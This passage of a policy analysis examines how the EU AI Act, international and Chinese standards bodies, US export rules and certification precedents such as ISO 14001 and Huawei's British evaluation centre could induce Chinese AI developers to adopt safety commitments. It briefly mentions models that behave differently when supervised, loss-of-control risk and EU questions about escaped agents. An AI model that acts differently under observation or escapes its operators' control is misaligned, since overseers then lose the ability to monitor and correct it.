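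Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. It requires more than the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, except on public disclosure.

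| | Safety framework promised at Seoul | EU safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | The company chooses | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Outside testing | The company explains what part outsiders play, if any | Required, with some exceptions |
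| If the risk is too high | The company promises not to develop or deploy the model | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Incidents | No deadline for reports | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads it | The public | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |

A Chinese signatory would have to show the AI Office a framework and a report on each model, whereas the Seoul commitments allowed Zhipu to share sensitive details only with its own government. China's Data Security Law of 2021 may also be an obstacle. It forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and it is unclear whether this ban covers a report to the AI Office.

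In return, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for that chapter.

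Signing adds little to C, the cost of compliance in the decision rule, because the Act already requires most of the work. A developer that plans to obey the Act therefore has good reason to sign, but signing would only draw attention to a developer that plans to ignore it. A Chinese company that signs now has also missed the best reward for signing. During the year ending in August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith.

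### No Chinese signatories

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer had signed any part. TechInformed had noted a year earlier that Chinese companies were absent from the first list.

The Chinese developers don't seem to have said publicly why they haven't signed the code, but Western companies that held back did give reasons. Meta refused the whole code because it thought Europe was on the wrong path. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to "overreach" in the other two. Meta refused even though it has far more European business than any Chinese start-up, so a company can evidently have reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with China.

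The transparency rules may be especially awkward for Chinese developers. The Commission's template for the training-data summary calls for the names of any models used to generate synthetic data, and US agencies have accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. But the law requires the summary from all developers, so a company can't avoid this disclosure by declining to sign the code.

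Mistral and Zhipu both signed the Seoul commitments, and both were on METR's list of companies without a framework in December 2025, but only Mistral signed the EU code. Mistral is based in Paris and can't leave the EU's jurisdiction, which is probably a large part of the reason.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

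These powers are a real change. As of May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data went to about 20 companies. The safety questions covered outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The copyright and training-data questions went to companies that had published no training-data summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, according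 to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). She didn't name the companies or say what they were asked. The requests are the only formal step towards Chinese developers under the Act so far, and there is no sign of an evaluation or a fine. In November she said that companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was studying the replies (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). By then the Commission had sent further questions about escaped agents, but only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

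An answer to a questionnaire is weak evidence of safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three European non-profits complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' figures for computing and test results. That will be hard with the present staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

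### What Europe is worth to a Chinese developer

DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot don't appear to publish their European revenue, but MiniMax's accounts allow a rough guess. Its foreign sales are running at about $142 million a year. If a fifth of that came from the EU, a share assumed only for illustration, its European sales would be about $28 million a year, with a gross profit of about $5 million. The maximum fine would equal roughly three years of that profit.

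The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, including MiniMax and Zhipu, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones. Alibaba reported revenue of about 996 billion yuan for the year to March 2025, so its maximum would be about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion) if the Commission counted the whole group. Alibaba therefore has far more to lose than the start-ups, mostly because of its revenue from businesses other than AI.

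A start-up that found the rules too expensive could leave the European market. It could easily block European users from its app or API, and it could exclude Europe in a model's licence. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model it released in November 2024, doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

Even a developer that gives its weights away would lose most of the European companies that might build on its models if it left the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into its own product anyway becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Few European companies would want to document and test someone else's model, so most would choose another.

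Downloaded models are harder to control because the AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model but can't retrieve the copies people already have. A European company can fine-tune a Chinese model without becoming its provider, unless it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The duties for the original model therefore stay with a company in Hangzhou or Beijing that may earn nothing from the European users. A cloud company with European customers would probably drop a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, but someone running it on their own server might not hear of the order.

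### Is a legal duty stronger than a voluntary inducement?

The best argument for a legal duty is that a company can't escape it by refusing to sign. The duty also binds rivals, so a careful developer loses less by delaying a model. And it gives somebody the job of checking compliance, which the Seoul organisers never did.

The EU has shown through its other digital laws that it can reach large Chinese companies. In 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million and Alibaba's AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act, according to Hancock's *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte*. Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods* reports that in October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations, which an independent auditor must check. That is more outside checking than any Chinese developer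 has accepted under a voluntary safety pledge. In November, however, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu's checks on illegal products were still too weak. Temu disputes this and can respond before any final decision. Both platforms also earn their money by selling to Europeans, while DeepSeek mostly gives its models away.

A legal duty achieves much less without enforcement. Providers have had to publish training-data summaries for new models since August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not done so seven months later. Smaller open-source developers had published theirs, so the task was not especially difficult.

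Enforcement is most doubtful against a company with no assets in the EU. Courts generally don't collect another country's regulatory fines, and a Chinese court is unlikely to do so for the EU. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without a European office, is a discouraging precedent. France's data-protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because it hadn't complied. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

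A short formula shows how much this matters. Let d be the chance that the AI Office catches a violation and acts on it, r the chance that it can collect the fine, X the fine, and M the value of the European business that the company would lose. Complying pays when

d × (r × X + M) > C

Suppose a company that doesn't comply has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, in which case it would be fined €15 million and lose €5 million in European earnings. Complying would cost €2 million. All these figures are invented except the fine. If the AI Office is sure to collect the fine, the expected loss from not complying is €4 million, so the company is better off complying. If the office can't collect any of it, the expected loss falls to €1 million, and the company is better off taking the risk. A developer with no earnings or assets in Europe has no financial reason to comply.

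The Act is therefore likely to influence Alibaba most and DeepSeek least, at least until DeepSeek sells more in Europe. To improve its chances with the companies in between, the Commission could offer another good-faith year to any developer that signs the safety chapter by a fixed date, even if it doesn't sign the other two chapters. xAI has already signed only the safety chapter. If the AI Office also agreed to evaluate models through an API, a Chinese company probably wouldn't need an export licence to take part. The offer would require little of the EU, and it would be worth most to companies like MiniMax that could lose European customers.

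## Seats and influence in AI standards bodies

Regulators and customers can compare developers' safety tests only if the developers test in roughly the same way. Standards bodies write down these common methods, and a company that helps write them can steer them towards what it already does. Chinese companies put a lot of effort into this work, and US export law does not rule it out. A seat in a standards body can therefore still serve as an inducement for them, but it is hard to withhold from a developer that tests badly.

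### How SC 42 makes a standard

SC 42 is the main international committee for AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it up in October 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so companies such as Alibaba can't join. Alibaba's engineers take part because the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) nominates them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) nominates experts for the United States. Participants don't always work for companies from their own country. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, but Wael Diab, whom ISO lists as chair until the end of 2027, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post.

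A project usually goes through five steps:

1. A national body proposes it on a form that names a project leader, and the members vote on whether to start, according to Standards Norway (2024).
2. A working group of experts writes the draft, and the project leader usually edits it.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, and the group revises it.
4. All national members of ISO and the IEC can vote. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.
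5. ISO and the IEC publish the standard.

For most other decisions, the ISO/IEC directives require only a simple majority of the participating members that vote. A technical specification, a less formal document for fields that are still changing, needs the committee's approval but does not go to the wider ballot. The editor has more influence than a member with one vote, because the editor chooses the first wording and everyone else has to argue for changes.

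The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, but companies can pay to join its standards arm and submit proposals under their own names. Only governments vote on texts with regulatory or policy consequences. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, lets companies themselves hold seats in some projects. Each company then has one vote, and a draft needs 75 per cent approval.

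### What a company gains by writing the text

The most direct gain from helping to write a standard is a lower cost of adapting to it. As an invented example, suppose a developer would spend $2 million adapting to a standard that others wrote but only $500,000 adapting to one it had helped write, and that taking part costs $400,000 in salaries and travel. The developer comes out $1.1 million ahead if the standard succeeds and loses $400,000 if the project fails, so taking part pays on average if the chance of success is above about 27 per cent. If the developer's own test becomes the reference, its rivals also have to change their methods while it keeps its own.

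Leading standards work also benefits companies at home. Some Chinese local governments have paid companies up to about 1 million yuan for leading an international standard. That is roughly a millionth of Alibaba's yearly revenue, so Alibaba probably cares more about its standing with officials. Domestic standards can also affect sales. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are leading a Chinese standard that grades how well businesses use AI, and participants see it as a key benchmark for a company's market position, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SESEC is a European project that follows standards work in China.

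### China's share of the work

China took an early interest in AI standards. SC 42 met in Beijing in April 2018, before there was consensus on which aspects of AI needed them, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. Chinese companies now work through a domestic committee that mirrors SC 42. By July 2025, the committee had 602 member companies and 106 experts registered with SC 42, including 23 recruited in 2024, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025*.

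Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's working groups, on data and on computational approaches to AI. By December 2025 they had led six published documents:

| Document | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24372:2021 | Computational approaches for AI | Technical report |
| TS 4213:2022 | Measuring how well models classify | Technical specification |
| 5259-4:2024 | Data quality | International standard |
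| 5392:2024 | Knowledge engineering | International standard |
| TR 17903:2024 | Machine-learning computing devices | Technical report |
| TS 8200:2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification |

ISO credits SC 42 with 59 standards that serve UN development goals, so the six are roughly a tenth of its output, a solid share for one country but far from control. Technical reports only give information, so nobody can comply with or break them. The controllability specification comes closest to the severe risks that safety commitments cover, because it deals with how an operator can observe an automated system and take over from it.

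Chinese experts were leading five more projects in December 2025. Four covered how to describe models, measure their performance, train them efficiently and add knowledge to them, and the fifth covered the risks of generative AI. Chinese experts have also worked through the IEEE on a series of standards for knowledge graphs (databases that link facts to one another). SESEC's two reports name Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as drafters but none of the start-ups. DeepSeek or Moonshot may not want to spare engineers for years of meetings.

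### Alibaba's project on generative AI

SAC proposed the project on generative AI, TS 25568, on a form dated 8 April 2024 and named An Qing, an Alibaba employee, as its leader. SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) compared the proposed project with 16 existing or planned standards. SAC pointed out that ISO's existing general guidance on managing AI risks lacked risk sources and controls specific to generative AI.

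The June 2024 outline lists eight objectives. One is to prevent catastrophic threats from generated knowledge, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons and help with hacking. Another covers models that might behave differently when people are supervising them. So Alibaba was leading work on these risks six months before it signed the Alliance commitments, whose testing clause mentions neither biology nor hacking. But the outline sets no thresholds, and it also calls for content that aligns with "mainstream social values", which seems closer to Beijing's content rules than to a safety test.

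SAC argued that it is inefficient to make companies responsible for risks at stages where they can't control them. That is reasonable for a small business using somebody else's model, but a developer of open-weight models could use the same principle to disclaim responsibility for anything that happens after a download. Alibaba is one of the largest such developers, so it has a commercial interest in how the final text divides responsibility.

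SAC asked for a 24-month schedule for *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 12 February 2025 as the starting date and shows that the text reached the committee-draft stage. Ireland's standards body runs the working group responsible, which deals with trustworthiness. SAC's plan called for publication on 20 January 2027, 33 months after the date on the proposal. Developers release new models every few months, so the guidance could be out of date when it appears.

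Alibaba Cloud's staff were also drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject by December 2025. They borrowed the international standard's framework but expected to change so much of the technical content that the national standard wouldn't count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first. Alibaba would have helped write both standards, but having to meet two different ones would reduce its saving from writing the international one.

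### Merit, numbers or state direction

Beijing directs the effort. In 2024 the industry ministry set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026. The mirror committee wants to submit more proposals, take leadership roles and turn Chinese standards into international ones. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance also names ISO, the IEC and the ITU as places to seek agreement on standards, according to SESEC (2025). A participation target explains why companies send people and proposals, but it doesn't explain why other countries accept those proposals, and it may even encourage ones that nobody needs.

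Having more experts helps a country in the working groups, where people with time to draft and answer comments get more of their wording into the text. It helps less in a ballot, because China's 106 experts share one national vote. Hosting a meeting can also add to a country's influence. When SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, 29 of the roughly 100 delegates were Chinese, and China promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

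The argument that Chinese projects succeed on merit is that they need foreign votes and that SAC identified a real gap in the existing guidance. The Chinese industry ministry's backing also failed to get Huawei's "New IP" plan to redesign internet protocols through the ITU. But nobody seems to have published a count of the Chinese proposals that SC 42 rejected, so their success rate is unknown. Most of the published documents also cover subjects that few countries would bother to oppose. State direction probably explains the number of Chinese proposals better than it explains their acceptance, but the evidence is limited.

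### The American exemption for standards work

The United States has had to decide whether its companies may share technology in meetings that Entity-listed companies attend. After it listed Huawei in May 2019, many American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies. Some of those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has changed the rule several times since, as it recounts in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*:

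| Date | Whom it covered | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Temporary permission for work on 5G standards |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Release of low-level technology in recognised standards organisations |
| September 2022 | Everyone listed under the main Entity List provision | Also certain software and encryption, but only for voluntary standards that the participants meant to publish |
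| July 2024 | Everyone under BIS's end-user restrictions | Also mandatory standards and work on standards already published |

The June 2020 version covered 114 Huawei affiliates, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020). The 2022 version still left companies nervous because it didn't cover the provisions under which BIS had by then listed more than 400 organisations. In 2024 BIS removed qualifying standards work from its export regulations because it judged that giving up American leadership in standards was more dangerous than releasing low-level technology.

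The exemption has two main limits. The technology or software must be not sensitive enough for the export-control list, listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in certain categories of encryption. The standard must also be public or on its way to publication. An American developer could therefore discuss with Zhipu how to test models for hacking, as part of writing a public standard, if what it disclosed fell within those categories. It couldn't use the exemption to send Zhipu advanced chips or to exchange confidential results that wouldn't contribute to a public standard.

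Standards work is thus one of the few forms of cooperation with listed companies that US law expressly permits. It could also produce useful safety information. One organisation warned BIS that listed companies might not disclose security flaws they found if standards bodies excluded them. But the exemption doesn't reward good conduct, because a listed company benefits whether or not it tests its models.

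Colville notes that China's own draft export controls of October 2026 mention participation in international AI standards-setting. A Chinese engineer might therefore need the commerce ministry's permission to bring restricted technology to a standards meeting.

### TC260's safety group and mutual recognition

The domestic committee TC260 matters more to most Chinese developers than SC 42 because its texts can become binding quickly. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 sits under the CAC, China's internet regulator, and published a plan for turning its first AI safety framework into standards only four months after the framework itself. Companies also help write these texts, and TC260 lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the video company Kuaishou among the drafters of its generative AI safety standard.

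In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, a subject it had previously handled alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. At its first meeting he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, included agents, guardrails and data security, but none was specifically about biological weapons or loss of control.

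Mutual recognition means a regulator accepts a test by an approved foreign laboratory without repeating it. The IEC already runs such a scheme for electrical goods, and both China and the United States are members. If a full set of tests costs a developer $1 million and three markets each require one, recognition saves the developer $2 million. The developer gets that saving only if its model passes, so the saving counts towards K in the decision rule.

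AI models are harder to test consistently than simple appliances such as kettles. A model's scores can differ between reports, as GLM-5.2's did, and may depend on whether the testers include the developer's filters. Laboratories would have to agree on the settings, number of attempts and model version. They would also have to name the model, which CAICT has mostly avoided in its published results. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of what it had added.

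The hardest problem is keeping test questions secret. A good biology test contains questions that nobody should publish, and developers can train their models on any public test. Laboratories could publish the method and keep the questions private, but the American exemption might not cover exchanging those questions with a listed company. Trust is also a problem. The working group's vice-chairs include officials from a police research institute and from a security evaluation centre that Western researchers link to China's Ministry of State Security. An American developer would hesitate to show these bodies its model's weaknesses, and Chinese developers would feel the same about a laboratory close to US intelligence.

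### Can a seat depend on safety conduct?

SC 42 can't offer Alibaba a seat in return for a safety framework, because SAC chooses China's experts. Other countries could vote against projects led by developers without frameworks, but they would be rejecting useful texts to punish their authors, and China could do the same to American projects. SAC could impose the condition itself by nominating experts only from companies that had published a framework. That would take almost no effort, but it would conflict with Beijing's wish for more experts and more proposals.

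Bodies that companies join directly have more freedom. In 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit, released a standard for testing the security of generative AI applications, written by researchers from Nvidia, Meta and elsewhere. Google, Microsoft, Ant, Baidu and Tencent were among the reviewers, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. A group like this could require every company that helps write a test to run it on its own latest model and share the result with the others. Competition lawyers would worry about any rule that let rivals exclude one another, but any company willing to do the work could take part.

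Excluding companies with poor safety records from standards bodies would shut out the ones whose methods most need to change, and they could write their own standards instead. In December 2025, a Chinese standards official told SESEC's observers and other participants that China was moving towards a "closed-loop" system, with domestic chips, models and tests. Exclusion would give it another reason to do so. Standards bodies would do better to keep drafting open and certify only models that pass a safety test. Companies with poor records could then influence the test, but they would get easier access to foreign markets only if their models passed. For that to work, a regulator or a large customer has to promise to accept the certificate, and none seems to have made Chinese developers such an offer yet.

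## Why Chinese firms joined voluntary standards in other industries

In other industries, buyers and governments have offered to accept Chinese companies' products if they pass an outside check, an offer AI developers still lack. Factories certified their management systems, Huawei let British inspectors read its source code, and metal refiners let auditors trace their ore. Some of these checks are decades old, long enough to see whether they changed companies' behavior and whether good results helped a company once relations between governments worsened.

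### Quality and environmental certificates

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are standards for how an organisation manages quality and its effects on the environment. A factory that wants an ISO 14001 certificate reviews its environmental practices, sets goals, puts named people in charge and plans how to correct problems. An auditor from an accredited certification body then checks this management system, but the standard sets no limit on how much the factory may pollute.

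Chinese organisations hold a remarkable share of the world's certificates. The totals below come from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

| Standard | Subject | Certificates worldwide | In China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | 44% |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 | 381,019 | 56% |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 542,527 | 355,480 | 66% |
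| ISO 50001 | Energy use | 38,482 | 14,459 | 38% |
| ISO 13485 | Medical devices | 31,215 | 4,595 | 15% |

China makes roughly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and holds a larger share than that of every certificate here except the medical one. But it isn't among the top ten countries for ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, though the tenth-placed country had only 155 certificates. Chinese certifiers may not have reported theirs, but if they did, Chinese companies are selective about which standards they join.

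These totals are poor evidence of year-to-year growth. The number of ISO 9001 certificates worldwide seems to have risen by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* notes that China supplied no data for 2023.

*The Role of the Government in Voluntary Environmental Protection Schemes* (Shin, 2005) reports that 94 firms in China had ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 1998. By October 2004 there were 5,064 certificates, still only about 7 per cent of the world total. At the end of 2002, 67 per cent of the certified firms had foreign investors and 18 per cent were state-owned. Chinese manuals called the certificate a "green passport", and after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, officials expected more foreign buyers to ask for it.

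The central government also promoted certification strongly. During pilot projects, some local governments paid up to half the certification fee, and others cut the taxes of certified firms. The city of Beijing made the certificate compulsory for construction projects because the central government wanted a "green" Olympics in 2008. In the decision rule's terms, the subsidies lowered C, the cost of compliance, and official approval made P, the political cost, negative. This makes it hard to tell how much of the growth was due to foreign customers. They probably mattered most in the early years, when exporters dominated the list of certified firms.

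### Symbolic and substantive adoption

A company can adopt a standard symbolically, by getting the certificate without changing its practice, or substantively, by changing its practice to meet the requirements. Both kinds of company can display the same certificate, so the number of certificates doesn't show how many companies changed their practice.

Two studies of firms in China suggest that customers affect how companies adopt standards. In one of them, *Globalization and the Environment* (2001), Christmann and Taylor surveyed firms about how they regulated their own environmental performance. Firms did more if they had multinational owners, sold to multinational customers or exported to developed countries. This doesn't prove that customers caused the extra effort, because multinationals may have chosen suppliers that were already cleaner.

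Christmann and Taylor's 2006 article, *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, is more useful here because it covers only firms that already had an ISO certificate. These firms decided how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and the penalties they expected for falling short. A customer that asked for the certificate but didn't check compliance could expect little compliance beyond the certificate itself.

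Suppose, for example, that following the standard properly costs a factory $50,000 a year more than pretending to follow it, and that losing its main customer would cost it $500,000 in profit. Proper compliance pays only if the customer is more than 10 per cent likely each year to discover the pretence and leave. A customer that visits every year can easily raise the chance above 10 per cent, but the chance stays near zero if the customer just files the certificate.

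In *Does the selection of ISO 14001 registrars matter?*, Fryxell, Lo and Chung studied 106 certified facilities in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They found only a weak positive relationship between the auditor's reputation and how well a facility's environmental policy statement conformed to the standard. Policy statements are the easiest part of the standard to get right, so a good auditor may make more difference to a facility's actual practices.

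China's ISO 14001 auditors were not very independent. Most of the 58 centres that could certify firms in June 2004 had close links with government agencies, and the environmental protection agency controlled the largest. Shin thinks state involvement helped the standard spread quickly but could undermine the credibility of its certificates. CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, would face the same doubt abroad about its new AI certificates.

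### Certificates as clubs

ISO seldom punishes anyone, yet its certificates sometimes change what companies do. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), explain this with Buchanan's theory of clubs. Members benefit from the standard's good reputation, which a factory without a certificate can't use. In return, each member pays for changes that benefit the public. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

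ISO 14001's rules are weak on paper. Companies with bad records can join and keep the certificate without showing that they obey environmental law any better, and there seems to be no penalty for members that ignore the standard. Potoski and Prakash tested whether it worked anyway, using records from 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified. They first estimated each facility's chance of joining from factors such as its size, emissions, past violations and inspections, because better-run factories might be more likely to join. They then compared how well certified and uncertified facilities complied with clean-air rules in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for that chance.

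ISO 14001 certification reduced the share of time facilities spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or just under two months over the two years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 14 points. The facilities were also American and subject to inspection by US environmental regulators. Prakash and Potoski later reported in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

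Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits made the difference, though they have no direct evidence. They contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, which threatened to expel members that kept falling short but did not appear to reduce their pollution. The comparison is rough, because the Responsible Care study measured emissions rather than violations. Still, it suggests that the Seoul organisers shouldn't expect much from the power to expel companies unless somebody also checks what those companies do.

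ISO 14001 appeals most to firms with middling records, according to Prakash and Potoski. Leaders may already have a good reputation, and laggards may face more work than the certificate is worth. Zhipu and Alibaba might therefore be more interested in an AI certificate than DeepSeek, which had lower safety grades and became famous without one.

A voluntary standard can also lose value to its members as more firms join. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen 2010) describes a tension between crowding and free-riding. The public gains from each new member, but the certificate becomes less distinctive. China has 381,019 ISO 14001 certificates, so holding one now does little to impress a buyer, though a factory without one may still lose the order.

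### Huawei's evaluation centre

A flaw in telecom equipment can expose a whole country's calls and data, so telecom operators have more reason than most buyers to inspect what they buy. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, began supplying BT's main network in 2005. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Staff with British security clearances examined the source code and hardware of products that British operators used.

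A parliamentary committee complained about this conflict of interest in 2013. The next year Britain added an oversight board with members from the government, the telecom operators and Huawei. Its chair was first a senior official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and later the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the evaluation centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

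In return, Huawei could sell to British operators. The operators could withhold that business by buying from other suppliers, and the government could ban it by law.

The board was broadly satisfied until 2018, when it reported shortcomings in Huawei's engineering. In March 2019 it reported no material progress on them and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The inspectors could not reliably confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building software from source code did not give repeatable results. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which made it very hard to keep the software patched. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think Chinese state interference had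 caused them.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. Operators kept buying from it, so the bad reports did it little harm at first. They counted against it in January 2020, when the government classed Huawei as a high-risk supplier, barred it from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. The National Cyber Security Centre gave Huawei's low engineering quality as one reason, along with Chinese intelligence law and hacking by the Chinese state.

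This compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, however good its reports from Banbury were. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

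The timing of countries' restrictions on Huawei probably depended more on commercial ties and diplomacy than on inspection. Australia, which had no inspection centre like Britain's, excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, two years before Britain did, so inspection may have delayed exclusion. But Germany had only a modest Huawei security laboratory in Bonn, and it did not agree a phase-out with its operators until July 2024, with deadlines in 2026 and 2029.

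### NESAS

The mobile industry had meanwhile created a security check for network equipment manufacturers in general, not just Huawei. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, launched the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) in 2019 with 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its equipment, and an accredited laboratory tests particular products against 3GPP's published requirements. Huawei and ZTE, the other large Chinese manufacturer, took part, as did Ericsson and Nokia.

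Manufacturers like the GSMA's scheme because it can replace separate tests for each operator or country. A laboratory can report that a product failed, but the GSMA can't stop anyone from selling it, so the result matters only if operators ask for it in their contracts.

NESAS was never meant to settle the argument about Chinese equipment, and it didn't. When the EU agreed its common approach to 5G security in January 2020, it asked governments to consider whether a foreign state could interfere with a supplier, which a laboratory can't test. In 2023 the European Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers, although both had put products through NESAS. Their results can still help them sell to operators in countries that haven't banned their equipment.

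### Mineral supply chains

Chinese metal refiners came under pressure over the source of their ore. In 2010 the US Congress required companies listed in the United States to investigate and disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where mines were financing armed groups. An electronics company could find out only by asking its suppliers, who had to ask theirs. Many of these supply chains led to smelters in China.

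The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance on carrying out such checks. In December 2015 a Chinese metals and minerals chamber of commerce, which works under the commerce ministry, issued its own guidelines, modelled on the OECD text and written with OECD help. Both have the same five steps. A company sets up a management system, identifies the risks in its supply chain, acts on them, has an outsider audit the chain's critical points, and reports publicly.

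Those critical points are usually smelters and refineries. Ore from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred plants, and metal is hard to trace once a plant has melted it, so auditing the plants is far cheaper than auditing every mine or phone factory.

The case of cobalt, a battery metal that the American law did not cover, shows how much influence a big customer can have. In January 2016 Amnesty International and a Congolese partner traced cobalt from mines where children worked to a subsidiary of Huayou Cobalt, a large Chinese refiner, and named well-known electronics and car brands that might be using it. That November the Chinese chamber launched a Responsible Cobalt Initiative, whose members included Huayou and Apple. In March 2017 Apple announced that it had suspended purchases of hand-mined Congolese cobalt while it worked on conditions at the mines. This gave refiners that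 wanted to win back customers a strong reason to accept audits.

The Chinese guidelines kept P low for the refiners because they were following a Chinese document from a body close to their own ministry. Foreign customers could recognise the steps because they matched the OECD's. This is probably the best precedent for putting the Seoul thresholds into a Chinese text, which the Alliance could do. The weakness, as with ISO 14001, is that an auditor sees only the paperwork and the plant on the day of the visit, and a trader can mix ore from a bad mine with ore from a good one long before then.

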